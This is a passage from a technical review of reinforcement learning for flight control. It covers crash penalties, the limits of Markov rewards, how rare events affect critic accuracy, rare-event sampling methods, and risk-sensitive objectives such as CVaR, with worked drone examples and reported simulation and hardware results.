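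If the axioms hold, there is a utility for each flight such that the operator always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. When Z is a crash, continuity implies that some small risk of a crash is worth taking for a slightly better flight. Anyone who flies a drone accepts such a risk, though the implication may sound unacceptable.

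On this account, an operator would be indifferent between A and B if the penalty for a loss of control were 180,000. An operator who would accept at most one loss of control in 1,000 flight hours in exchange for B's extra 0.02 per step implicitly sets the penalty at 18 million. The expected return would rank the controllers correctly if the reward included this penalty.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that penalties can work in systems without randomness. Above some finite size, a penalty for failure makes the optimal controller avoid failure from every state where this is possible. That controller also performs the original task as well as any safe controller can.

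*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the penalty that allows for randomness. It multiplies the range of the rewards by the longest expected length of an episode, and divides by the smallest difference that the choice of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. For A and B in ten-minute flights, this gives $1 \times 150{,}000 \div \tfrac{1}{60}$, or 9 million. That is 50 times the 180,000 calculated above, because the formula allows for a reward difference of 1 per step, whereas A and B differ by only 0.02. In this example the result is a safe overestimate, although *ROSARL* presents it as the smallest penalty that works.

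They also tested the approach on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching any hazard. A program that estimated the penalty from its own value function collided far less often than two standard methods that put a limit on collisions, but it earned less reward. However, collisions were common during training, so the program had many to learn from.

### From utilities to step-by-step rewards

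The theorem assigns a utility to a whole flight, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each step. Bowling and colleagues show that the four axioms do not guarantee that such rewards exist, at least if each reward may depend only on the latest observation and action (a Markov reward). A fifth axiom is needed. It requires, roughly, that adding the same step before two possible continuations of a flight scales the difference in their utilities by a factor that depends only on that step, called the discount.

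Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. In one example, a robot on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes the same way. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal, then left and up must both be best actions in every square, so a robot that switches between them does just as well. No Markov reward can make the two consistent policies optimal without also making the mixture optimal. Abel and colleagues also drew tasks of this kind at random in environments with a handful of states, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward.

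This is a weak reply to the objection about crashes. The grid example fails because the robot's state does not record which way it went before, which the designers could add. A crash is already visible in the state, so a Markov reward can penalise it.

Limits on the failure rate are a more serious difficulty. An operator might require that a drone lose control at most once per 100 flight hours, and want the highest-reward controller that meets this limit. We can compare A with two new controllers.

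| Controller | Average reward | Loses control | Meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | Never | Yes |
| C | 0.95 | Once in 50 hours | No |
| D | 0.91 | Once in 200 hours | Yes |

The operator's rule ranks D first, A second and C last. A penalty puts A above C only if it exceeds $0.05 \times 45$ million, or 2.25 million. It puts D above A only if it is less than $0.01 \times 180$ million, or 1.8 million. No penalty meets both conditions, and none puts D first.

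Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved this in general. Apart from a few trivial cases, no Markov reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule of the form "maximise one reward, provided that another reaches a threshold". They point out that a reward can always make one chosen policy optimal if the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. A reward for copying D's actions would do so, but the designers would already need D to write it. Skalse and Abate consider the whole ranking important because training on a complex problem seldom finds the optimum, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training finds.

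A decision theorist can answer that the operator's rule is incoherent. The rule ranks A above C. But if the operator tosses a coin before each flight to choose between A and C, the drone loses control once in 100 hours on average, which meets the limit, and earns 0.925 per step. The rule therefore ranks the coin toss above flying A every time, which violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about constraints with a different example.

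This answer shows that the rule does not maximise any expected utility, but not that the operator should abandon it. A practical advantage of limiting the failure rate is that nobody has to decide how much smoother flight would justify losing a drone. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) offers some support for keeping the two goals separate, because it shows that several reward functions together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, which a single one cannot always do.

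Attitudes to risk cause a further problem. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists describe such a preference with a utility that rises more slowly as the return grows. Skalse and Abate proved that, for $\gamma \geq 0.5$, no Markov reward has a return equal to such a utility of the original return on every conceivable trajectory. One remedy is to include the reward earned so far in the state. Another is to change the objective, as methods based on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) do. The result does not rule out crash penalties, because a penalty changes how flights rank against each other, whereas such a utility preserves their ranking.

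Choosing the right controller requires accurate probabilities as well as the right utilities. Suppose that B loses control once in 10 hours of real flight but only once in 100 hours in the simulator. With a penalty of 200,000, A has the higher expected return in real flight. But in the simulator, the penalty reduces B's expected reward by only about 0.002 per step, which is less than its advantage of 0.02, so training there still favors B.

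### The cost of a very large penalty

Abel and colleagues note that a reward function both defines a task and guides a program that is learning it. The expected-utility objection concerns only how the reward function defines the task. A penalty of 180,000 may describe the operator's preferences perfectly and still make learning very difficult.

At B's rate of failure, a training run of a million steps has about a 10% chance of containing at least one loss of control. In the other 90% of runs, the penalty never appears in the data, so its size makes no difference. When it does appear, it dominates the critic's squared error. In the DDPG example, the critic estimated 80 where the target was 85.05, a squared error of about 25. A crash record with a target of −180,000 has a squared error of about 32 billion, roughly 1.3 billion times as large.

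Designers could rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 again. The penalty would then become 0, and all rewards for ordinary flight would lie between 0.999994 and 1. The difference of 0.02 between A and B would shrink to about 0.0000001, close to the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use. The critic would need very high accuracy to learn anything about smoothness or tracking.

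Under Massiani and colleagues' theorem, any penalty above the minimum is enough, but they warn that in practice a very large one can cause poor exploration and numerical instability. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, although designers often cannot compute it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured the trade-off on a small grid with a lava square. Policies trained with too small a penalty entered the lava, while large penalties slowed learning.

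The objection refutes the claim that expected discounted reward is inadequate in itself. If an operator's preferences are coherent and also satisfy the fifth axiom, some reward function represents them. But the objection doesn't support the reward functions that Mysore and El Mabsout and their colleagues used, which lie between 0 and 1. With a reward like that and $\gamma = 0.99$, B ranks above A, and neither more training nor a perfect critic would change the order.

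## Why a learned Q-value is least accurate for rare events

If the designers of the rate controller add a penalty of 180,000 for losing control, controllers A and B have equal exact Q-values. A larger penalty gives A the higher value. But training uses a critic's estimates instead of exact Q-values, and those estimates tend to be least accurate in the rare situations where the penalty applies.

The exact Q-value depends only on the policy and its environment, so collecting more data does not change it. In a small problem, a programmer can compute it. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so for a chain of 15 states by solving linear equations. For a quadrotor, a program has to rely on the critic's estimate $Q_\phi(s,a)$ instead.

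A learned Q-value can be wrong for several reasons, all of which rarity makes worse. The replay buffer may hold no records of a situation, or so few that their average is off by chance. Training may also use the records too seldom to correct the estimate. And because one set of network weights produces the estimates for all states, weight changes that improve the estimates for some states may worsen the estimate for another.

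### How the loss weights each state

The critic's loss is an average over records, so a state counts in proportion to how often it appears:

$$L(\phi) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q_\phi(s,a) - y\right)^2 \,\middle|\, s,a\right], \qquad y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\phi'}(s', \pi_{\theta'}(s')).$$

Here $d(s,a)$ is the share of the buffer's records with state $s$ and action $a$. In a neural network, these shares affect which errors remain at the end of training, as well as how fast and how reliably each Q-value improves. In a lookup table with a separate entry for each state and action, they would affect only the speed and reliability of improvement.

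Once in 9 million steps, B without the penalty meets a gust that it handles wrongly, and it crashes 125 steps later. If the critic values all 125 steps at 92, as if the air were calm, its estimates are too high by between 26 and 91, because the exact values fall from 66 to below 1. But the loss compares each estimate with a target made of the reward plus the discounted next estimate. For the first 124 records this target is $0.92 + 0.99 \times 92 = 92$, so they add nothing to the loss. Only the crash record has an error, because its target is the reward alone. Averaged over 9 million records, its squared error of about 8,300 adds 0.0009 to the loss, as much as an error of 0.03 at every ordinary step.

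Correcting the other 124 estimates takes time because one-step targets carry the effect of a crash back only one record at a time. If the program draws batches of 100 from a buffer of a million records, it draws a given record about once in 10,000 updates. In a lookup table, the crash would therefore take about 1.25 million updates to affect the estimate for the moment the gust hit. A network can be faster because neighbouring states resemble each other, so an update for one also changes the estimates for the others. For the same reason, however, updates on ordinary flight can raise the estimates for the gust again.

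The policy update also averages over the buffer, so a rare state has little influence on the policy even if the critic values it correctly. *SMAC* (2026) points out that the policy may learn bad actions that the critic has overrated. *IADD-TR* (2026) describes the same problem for rare actions. The standard update fits common actions more closely and leaves the estimates for rare ones highly inaccurate. The policy update can then amplify those errors.

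### Controller B in a buffer of one million transitions

With a penalty of 180,000, B's true average reward is 0.90 per step: 0.92 from ordinary flight, less 0.02 for its losses of control. A buffer of one million transitions has only about a 10% chance of containing a loss of control. If it contains none, the average omits the penalty and appears to be 0.92. If it contains one, the penalty lowers the average by 0.18, nine times its true effect, to 0.74.

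The standard deviation of the reward per step is about $180{,}000 \times \sqrt{1/9{,}000{,}000} = 60$. If the steps are independent, the standard error of the average over $N$ steps is $60/\sqrt{N}$. Reducing this error to 0.01, half of the penalty's effect, takes 36 million steps, or 40 flight hours, in which B loses control only about four times. Measuring the penalty's effect to within 10% would take about 100 losses of control and 1,000 hours. The policy would also have to stay the same throughout, but it changes with every update during training.

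### Saturated motors and average reward

Rare commands can likewise have too little influence on training. For example, El Mabsout and colleagues saw PPO agents run every motor at full power. Equal thrust on all sides does not turn the drone, so the tracking error is roughly the commanded rotation rate, which was usually small.

This failure did not show in the average reward. PPO and standard DDPG both averaged just under 0.4, although the DDPG agents varied their motor commands to follow the target. TD3, a successor to DDPG, earned about as much and also often saturated the motors. Agents that averaged above 0.8 were usually responsive enough to fly a real drone.

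The mix of commands cannot be the whole explanation, because an older implementation of PPO learned to track the commands well, though with erratic motor outputs. El Mabsout and colleagues' result is evidence that a useless controller can still have a good average score. It is only weak evidence that a critic misjudged the large commands, because they did not report the critics' errors.

### Drawing rare records more often

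The simplest remedy is to change how the program draws records from the buffer. *Directed Information* (2026), which applies DDPG to problems in communications, groups similar records into clusters because DDPG often fails to improve the policy in rarely visited states. The program picks one of the clusters with equal probability, then picks a record from it. With 20 clusters, a cluster containing only the 125 records of B's crash would supply about 5 records in every batch of 100. Ordinary sampling would draw one of those 125 records about once in 80 batches.

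Reweighting the records speeds up learning from the crash but adds no information about other crashes. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) separates error due to limited data from error due to unfinished training. Drawing all records equally often minimises the first, while a distribution that favours coverage can need fewer updates. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) notes that if the buffer has no record of an action in a given state, reweighting cannot create one.

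Oversampling can also bias the critic. If the program draws extra records in which calm air turns into a gust, the critic undervalues calm flight, because gusts follow calm air more often in the sample than in reality. Correcting this requires the true probability of a gust. Drawing extra records of a drone that is already in a gust does not change the correct values for those states.

### Raising the event rate in the simulator

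Frank and colleagues use that probability in an algorithm called REASA (rare-event adaptive stochastic approximation). It estimates the value $V(s)$ of a fixed policy in a simulator that can generate rare events at any chosen rate. Each step has four parts:

1. The policy chooses an action. The program decides whether a rare event occurs, using a raised probability $\hat\varepsilon(s)$ instead of the natural $\varepsilon(s)$, and the simulator produces the reward and next state.
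2. The program computes an importance weight $w$, the outcome's natural probability divided by its probability in the simulator. This is $\varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon$ if the event occurred and $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon)$ if it did not.
3. It corrects the estimate with a weighted target, where $\alpha$ is the step size:
$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[\, w\,(r + \gamma V(s')) - V(s) \,\right].$$
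4. It updates two running estimates, $C_{\text{rare}}$ and $C_{\text{normal}}$, of how much rare and normal transitions contribute to the value of $s$. It then sets $\hat\varepsilon = |C_{\text{rare}}| / (|C_{\text{rare}}| + |C_{\text{normal}}|)$, within limits that keep both outcomes possible.

The full algorithm also passes each correction back to recently visited states. The raised rate of rare events starts at one half. If the natural rate is 0.001, a rare event then has a weight of 0.002 and a normal step has a weight of 1.998. The rare event happens 500 times as often as it naturally would, but each occurrence counts 1/500 as much, so the average is still correct.

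For B, suppose the penalty arrives in the same step as the gust. The rare contribution is then 0.02 and the normal one about 90, so the rule would give one gust every 4,500 steps, or every 18 seconds instead of every 10 hours. Each penalty would be weighted by 1/2,000. Ignoring ordinary variation in the reward, reaching a standard error of 0.01 would take about 72 seconds of simulated flight instead of 40 hours.

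Frank and colleagues first tested REASA on randomly generated chains of ten ordinary states and one rare state, with the rare event naturally occurring at a rate of 0.001. For every transition REASA received, they gave ordinary temporal-difference learning 2,300, enough for a 90% chance of seeing a rare event. Ordinary learning used 11.5 million transitions to REASA's 5,000, but REASA was still more accurate on average across 70 runs. REASA did nearly as well as an earlier algorithm that has to know and control every transition probability.

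In their telecommunications problem, REASA raised the daily probability of a link failure to 0.155, so that each link failed about every 54 days instead of every four years. Its estimate settled quickly. Ordinary learning reached the same value in longer runs, after much larger swings. (They give the natural daily probability as 0.00896, but nine links that each fail once in 1,460 days give about 0.0062.)

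Any error in the assumed natural rate carries over to the value estimate. If gusts are ten times as common as the engineers think, REASA will underestimate their effect on the value by about a factor of ten. Frank and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges for lookup tables and for linear functions of chosen features, but the proof does not cover neural networks. REASA also cannot oversample a loss of control that the policy itself causes, because the simulator has no setting for how often this happens.

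### Choosing simulator conditions actively

When engineers don't know which conditions are dangerous, they can search for them with ALOQ (alternating optimisation and quadrature), a method by Paul and colleagues. ALOQ fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the return for any combination of policy and simulator condition and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. It first picks a policy whose average return, weighted by the natural probabilities of the conditions, is either high or still uncertain. It then picks the condition in which a trial would most reduce the uncertainty about that average, runs the trial in the simulator, and adds the result to the model. ALOQ needs no importance weights, because the model keeps the return in each condition separate from the condition's probability.

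Paul and colleagues tested ALOQ on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. In one version of the task, some settings of a joint had a 5% chance of breaking it. Two standard policy-gradient methods, one of which was TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, solved the task when breakages were not possible. When they were added, both methods settled on poor policies and did not recover in 10,000 simulator runs.

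In another version, too much torque could break a joint, and the program had to infer the joint friction from earlier trials. The table compares ALOQ's policy with the best policy for the most probable friction value and with a version of ALOQ that chose friction values at random.

| Policy | Average cost | Trials with cost below 20 | Trials with cost of 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 19.82 | 61.3% | 0.2% |
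| Best for the most probable friction | 28.76 | 67.1% | 4.2% |
| ALOQ with random friction | 25.95 | 0% | 5.5% |

ALOQ's policy had fewer trials with the lowest penalty than the policy for the most probable friction, but it avoided over 95% of the high-penalty failures. In a separate test, ALOQ chose a walking pattern for a six-legged robot whose legs might be shortened or missing. The pattern also worked on the real robot, which the researchers tested with damage only to the two rear legs.

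ALOQ cannot train a flight controller's network directly, because its statistical model works only with a few policy parameters. ALOQ did poorly on a simple test problem with 47 parameters, and a network with 13 inputs, two layers of 32 neurons and four outputs has more than 1,600.

*Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2019) replaces the policy's parameters with a short summary, or fingerprint. The fingerprint consists of the number of updates made and the mean and spread of either the states the policy visits or the actions it takes. In each round, a statistical model uses the fingerprint to predict which mix of simulator conditions will produce the best policy after one more update. TRPO makes that update with trajectories from the chosen mix. The program then measures the new policy's average return under the natural probabilities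 of the simulator conditions and adds the result to the model.

One test of fingerprint policy optimisation used a simulated four-legged robot with a 5% chance of damage at speeds above 2. Under plain TRPO, performance dropped after about 750 updates, because the policies had learned to exceed that speed and training included too little damage for them to learn to slow down. Fingerprint policy optimisation raised the probability of damage to around 50% and avoided the drop. Fixed probabilities between 30% and 70% eventually produced equally good policies, but learning was slower at first. For this robot, most of the benefit therefore came from making damage common, and adjusting its probability mainly sped up learning.

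In another test, a simulated two-legged runner could earn a large bonus for reaching a higher speed, but only in 2% of trials. Plain TRPO did not learn to earn the bonus. Computing the update from every condition, weighted by its natural probability, worked better but still performed much worse than fingerprint policy optimisation, which sampled the rare target in 50% to 60% of trials.

The method does not correct its updates with importance weights, so they are biased towards the conditions it oversamples. It limits the effect of this bias by evaluating each new policy under the natural probabilities. Without that check, training B with extra gusts would optimise it for much windier conditions than occur naturally.

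He, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to larger policies in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. They train a small network on past successes and failures to score how risky a situation is, and collect more data in risky situations. They then resample the data so that situations appear about as often as they naturally would. On two simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained this way failed in 2.34% of trials after 12 rounds, compared with 3.36% for policies trained on randomly collected data.

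He and colleagues reduced the failure rate of a simulated four-legged robot from 0.0358% to 0.0147%. Training lowered it to 0.0243%, and the rest of the drop came from changing the risk score at which a specialist policy takes over from the original one. They keep the original policy because training on rare cases can weaken ordinary performance. In a small classification problem that illustrates this, covering more kinds of rare case raised accuracy on the added kinds from 45.4% to 77.2%. The same amount of data then covered fewer kinds of ordinary case, and accuracy on ordinary cases fell from 92.4% to 70.8%.

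None of these experiments involved an aircraft. In the test problems for ALOQ and fingerprint policy optimisation, the rare event also carried a penalty or bonus large enough to affect which policy was best. With a reward between 0 and 1, better sampling would only give a more precise estimate of B's advantage over A.

### Learning about rare events from ordinary steps

The figure of 40 hours applies to measuring B's average reward directly. Temporal-difference learning sometimes needs far less data, because it can combine parts of different flights. Suppose a drone loses control only after an oscillation grows through six stages. At each stage, the oscillation has a 1 in 10 chance of getting worse, and otherwise the drone recovers. An oscillation that enters the first stage therefore has a one in a million chance of ending in a loss of control. Measuring that probability to within 10% by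 counting would take about 100 million oscillations. If the simulator can start the drone at any stage, the six probabilities can be measured separately and multiplied. The same precision then takes 5,400 observations of each stage, or 32,400 in total.

Cheng and Weare (2024) proved in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* that the relative variance of a least-squares temporal-difference estimate grows at most like the cube of the number of states. The method uses short trajectories to estimate how likely each state is to lead to each other state, then solves the value equations for all states at once. Direct averaging often needs a number of trajectories inversely proportional to the small probability being estimated, and that number can grow exponentially with the number of states.

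The proof assumes a finite number of states, a fixed policy, a separate table entry for each state and independent trajectories. It also assumes that trajectories sometimes start from each state that precedes the event. The result also depends on how the rare event happens. In Cheng and Weare's test problem, a step to a neighbouring state always has a probability of at least 13%, and the event is rare only because it takes many such steps in the unlikely direction. A gust that arrives in a single step with a probability of 1 in 9 million involves no intermediate steps, so observing it often enough still takes millions of samples unless the programmer raises its rate. Cheikhi and Russo, in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, also found that the advantage over direct estimation depends on the structure of the problem and can be enormous.

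A neural critic violates most of these assumptions. The policy it evaluates keeps changing, its records come from the same flights, and it makes small corrections instead of solving all the equations at once. Cheng and Weare note that their analysis covers the error from limited data but not the error from approximating a continuous problem, which a network has to do. Their bound also gets worse as the probability of starting in any one state falls, and a replay buffer filled by ordinary flight contains very few records of the states that lead to a crash.

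Partial flights can also be combined to train a neural critic, because it too learns from single transitions. It can learn the value of a violent oscillation from simulated flights that begin in one, without needing a gust to cause it. A programmer can supply records of such states by starting some flights in spins, fast rolls and steep descents. The critic still needs the correct probability of entering these states to value ordinary flight correctly.

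## Objectives that give more weight to the worst outcomes

As long as the reward lies between 0 and 1 and training maximises its mean, even an exact critic will assign a higher value to controller B, which flies more smoothly but sometimes crashes, than to controller A, which never crashes. Designers who don't want to choose a penalty for crashes can keep the reward but replace the expected return with an objective that gives more weight to bad flights.

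### Four alternatives to the mean

Let $G$ be the return of one flight. Mean minus variance, a criterion from portfolio theory, subtracts a penalty for spread:

$$J_{\text{MV}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\, \text{Var}[G].$$

The designers choose the weight $\lambda$. Unusual commands, states and conditions affect this objective only if they change the return. The penalty applies to unusually high returns as well as low ones.

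The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of flights:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_0^\alpha F_G^{-1}(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

Here $F_G^{-1}(\tau)$ is a quantile, the return that a fraction $\tau$ of flights fall below. CVaR depends only on the tail of low returns.

A limit on the failure probability keeps the mean as the goal but excludes controllers that fail too often:

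$$\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_\pi(F) \le \delta.$$

This criterion depends on what the designers define as a failure. If they choose tumbling or hitting the ground, the criterion covers the most extreme states, whatever the return. Many learning programs limit an expected cost instead. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Distributional Representation for Trustworthy Quadrotor UAV Tracking Control* (Wang and Boyle, 2023) requires that $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t g_t] \le b$, where $g_t$ is the cost at step $t$. If a crash costs 1, everything else costs 0 and $\gamma = 1$, the expected cost equals the probability of a crash. At $\gamma = 0.99$, later crashes count for less, as they do in the Q-value.

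The worst-case criterion uses a set $\mathcal{M}$ of models, such as simulators with different winds or motor faults, and maximises the return in the least favourable one:

$$\max_\pi\, \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}}\, \mathbb{E}_m[G].$$

It covers unusual conditions only if they are in the set. It does not weight conditions by probability, so one that almost never occurs counts as much as one that occurs on every flight.

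### CVaR at 5% for controllers A and B

Suppose we score each ten-minute flight by its average reward per step, with zero reward for every step after a crash. For simplicity, assume that all of a controller's flights without a crash score the same, and that B's crashes happen halfway through the flight, as they do on average. A then scores 0.90 on every flight, while B scores 0.92 on a flight without a crash and 0.46 on a flight with one.

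B crashes on one flight in 60, or 1.67% of flights. These crashes make up a third of its worst 5%, and ordinary flights make up the rest:

$$\text{CVaR}_{5\%}(B) = \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.46 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.92 \approx 0.77.$$

A's worst flights score 0.90, so A wins without any crash penalty.

If B crashed once in 6,000 flights, crashes would make up 1/300 of its worst 5% of flights. Its CVaR would be about 0.92, and B would again rank first, as it does whenever it crashes less than about once in 460 flights. To rank A first at one crash in 6,000, the designers would have to set $\alpha$ below about 0.4%, and an even rarer crash would require an even smaller $\alpha$. CVaR at a fixed $\alpha$ therefore has the same weakness as the mean, but only for much rarer events.

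The other criteria give these results:

| Criterion | Winner if B crashes once in 60 flights | Winner if B crashes once in 6,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | B | B |
| Mean minus variance, $\lambda = 10$ | A | B |
| CVaR at 5% | A | B |
| At most one crash in 600 flights | A | B |
| Worst case, with a gust that B cannot handle in the set | A | A |

At a crash rate of one in 6,000 flights, mean minus variance would rank A first only if $\lambda$ exceeded about 565. With a weight that large, it would also rank a controller that always scored 0.90 above one that scored 0.90 on half its flights and 0.91 on the other half, although the second controller never does worse.

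The safer version of B meets the limit because the operator has decided that one crash in 6,000 flights is tolerable. The worst-case criterion rules out B however rarely it crashes, but would select B if the gust were missing from the set.

### Learning the whole distribution of returns

An ordinary critic estimates only the mean return, which is not enough to compute CVaR or variance. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Systems* that a method that learns a single risk measure cannot be used for others, whereas many measures can be computed from a distribution.

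Let $Z^\pi(s,a)$ be the random return after action $a$ in state $s$, so that $Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[Z^\pi(s,a)]$. The equation that links neighbouring Q-values also holds for whole distributions:

$$Z^\pi(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r + \gamma Z^\pi(s',a').$$

The $D$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. A common type of critic represents the distribution of the return by its quantiles. Given a state $s$, an action $a$ and a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1, it outputs $Z_\phi(s,a;\tau)$, an estimate of the return's $\tau$-quantile.

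To train it, the program takes a transition from the replay buffer, picks levels $\tau$ and $\tau'$, and computes the difference between target and estimate:

$$\delta = r + \gamma Z_{\phi'}(s',a';\tau') - Z_\phi(s,a;\tau).$$

It then adjusts the network to reduce an asymmetric loss. At $\tau = 0.1$, an error has a weight of 0.9 if the target is below the estimate and 0.1 if it is above. The estimate settles where about one target in ten falls below it. For large errors, the loss grows linearly rather than quadratically, so a single crash record with a large penalty dominates training less than it does with an ordinary critic.

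Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, explain how to obtain a CVaR policy from such a network. For each available action, the program draws $K$ levels at random between 0 and $\alpha$, averages the network's estimates at those levels, and chooses the action with the highest average:

$$\pi_\alpha(s) = \arg\max_a \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} Z_\phi(s,a;\tau_k), \qquad \tau_k \sim U[0,\alpha].$$

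For example, suppose a drone near an obstacle can fly fast or slowly. Flying fast yields a return of 45 nine times in ten and −25 otherwise, while flying slowly always yields 35. At $\alpha = 1$, the program compares means of 38 and 35 and selects fast flight. With the same network but $\alpha = 0.1$, it compares −25 with 35 and selects slow flight.

This works when the program can list the actions. A controller that moves an elevator through a continuous range needs a separate policy network. *DSAC*, by Ma, Chen and colleagues, presents such a method, distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC). It adds a distributional critic to soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that rewards varied actions to encourage exploration. The policy update raises a risk measure of the learned distribution instead of its mean.

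Choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step does not necessarily maximise the CVaR of a whole flight. For a whole flight, the worst 5% is fixed at take-off, so once a flight has gone well enough to be outside it, further risk no longer matters. The policy above uses a new worst 5% in every state. In *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Abdin (2026) notes a similar problem with mean minus variance, for which the best plan for a whole mission need not consist of the best decision at each step.

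Discounting can also change which of A and B scores higher. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and 250 steps a second, the distribution of $Z$ covers little more than the next second or two, in which B almost never crashes. In calm flight, the CVaR of $Z$ at 5% is about 91.98 for B and 90 for A, so B scores higher even at one crash in 60 flights, the rate at which A scored higher when we counted whole flights. Liu and colleagues' drone also had $\gamma = 0.99$ but made only ten decisions a second, so rewards 6.9 seconds ahead kept half their weight. That is long enough for a collision to affect the choice of action.

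### Tests on a simulated Cessna

In *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Seres, Liu and van Kampen (2023) of Delft University of Technology tested DSAC on a simulated Cessna Citation II, a small business jet. They trained ten agents with each of SAC, risk-neutral DSAC and risk-averse DSAC. Each agent adjusted the elevator, ailerons and rudder 100 times a second to follow target pitch and roll angles without sideslip. Training lasted 250 episodes of 30 seconds. The reward depended only on the tracking error, with no penalty for a stall or a crash.

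The risk-averse agents used the Wang risk measure, which gives more weight to low quantiles but, unlike CVaR, still counts the high ones. Seres and colleagues chose a setting that gives the worst 5% of returns about 13% of the weight. If we apply it to the whole-flight scores above, B scores about 0.896 at one crash in 60 flights, slightly less than A.

| | SAC | Risk-neutral DSAC | Risk-averse DSAC |
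|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | −149 | −122 | −118 |
| Standard deviation of return | 177 | 32 | 31 |
| Normalised tracking error | 12.5 | 12.4 | 12.0 |

The 82% drop in the standard deviation was statistically significant, but the gain in average return was not. The drop was the same for both kinds of DSAC, so it came from learning the distribution rather than from risk aversion.

A separate test did show an effect of risk aversion. Seres and colleagues commanded a sustained climb and then, after 60 seconds, a pitch angle of 45 degrees, which the aircraft could not reach without stalling. The risk-neutral agent deflected the elevator further, set off oscillations and lost altitude. The risk-averse agent held the wing at 10 degrees to the airflow and kept climbing, although it received less reward by the end of the episode. The result covers only one type of manoeuvre and does not include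 a failure rate.

Vieira dos Santos and van Kampen (2025), in *Safe & Intelligent Control*, obtained less favourable results for DSAC with the same type of aircraft, also in simulation. They trained three agents with SAC and three with DSAC, and flew each agent five times on each of three tracking tasks. The average tracking error was higher with DSAC on all three tasks. On the third, for example, it was 18.7%, against 16.6% with SAC. The results also varied more with DSAC, the opposite of what Seres and colleagues found. One of the three DSAC agents was already much worse than the others after training, and with so few agents it had a large effect on the average.

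The ranking reversed when Vieira dos Santos and van Kampen added layers that continued to learn during flight. In the third task, tracking error fell to 3.0% with DSAC and 4.1% with SAC. When the ailerons lost 90% of their effectiveness, the errors were 6.1% with DSAC and 9.1% with SAC, compared with nearly 29% for both agents without the extra layers. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning in flight. The study measured tracking error, not how often the aircraft lost control.

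### Tests on drones and a simulated spacecraft

Liu and colleagues tested CVaR on a real drone, a 27.5-gram Crazyflie with four laser rangefinders. The network ran on a laptop and set the drone's velocity, while a conventional controller on board kept the drone stable. The drone earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 25 for a collision. It also lost points for taking time and for flying close to obstacles. They trained the network in a simple two-dimensional simulator with random obstacles.

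The table compares fixed values of $\alpha$ with an adaptive version, which lowers $\alpha$ when the lower half of the learned distribution spreads out and raises it when that half narrows. The results come from 100 simulated environments with 12 obstacles each.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Navigation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral ($\alpha = 1$) | 57% | 41% | 2% | 8.1 s |
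| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 66% | 28% | 6% | 9.5 s |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 59% | 17% | 24% | 18.5 s |
| Adaptive | 70% | 15% | 15% | 11.8 s |

The risk-neutral policy had a lower average return than the policy with $\alpha = 0.1$ (16.3 against 20.4), even though it was supposed to maximise the average. Its critic may have underestimated the risk of collisions. Discounting may also have contributed, because it favours a quick arrival.

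In the real-world tests, each policy flew 15 times through rooms with artificial trees, boards and cylinders. The risk-neutral policy collided five times, and the other two ($\alpha = 0.1$ and adaptive) never did. If the risk-neutral policy and the one with $\alpha = 0.1$ were equally likely to collide, and the flights were independent, there would be about a 2% chance that all five collisions involved the risk-neutral policy. Independence may not hold, though, because three of the five collisions came from the same starting point in the same room. In the first room, the average flight took 10.1 seconds with the risk-neutral policy, 14.4 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 12.3 with the adaptive policy.

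Wang and Boyle trained a policy with a limit on expected cost and tested it in simulation and on a real quadrotor in the wind from two fans. The policy estimates the force of the wind, and a conventional planner uses the estimate to fly the drone. Each time step outside the permitted area or speed range, or in an unsafe zone, adds 1 to the cost. Training lowers the cost when the estimated cost is above the limit, and otherwise raises the expected reward. The critic is distributional, but the objective uses only the means of the distributions it predicts.

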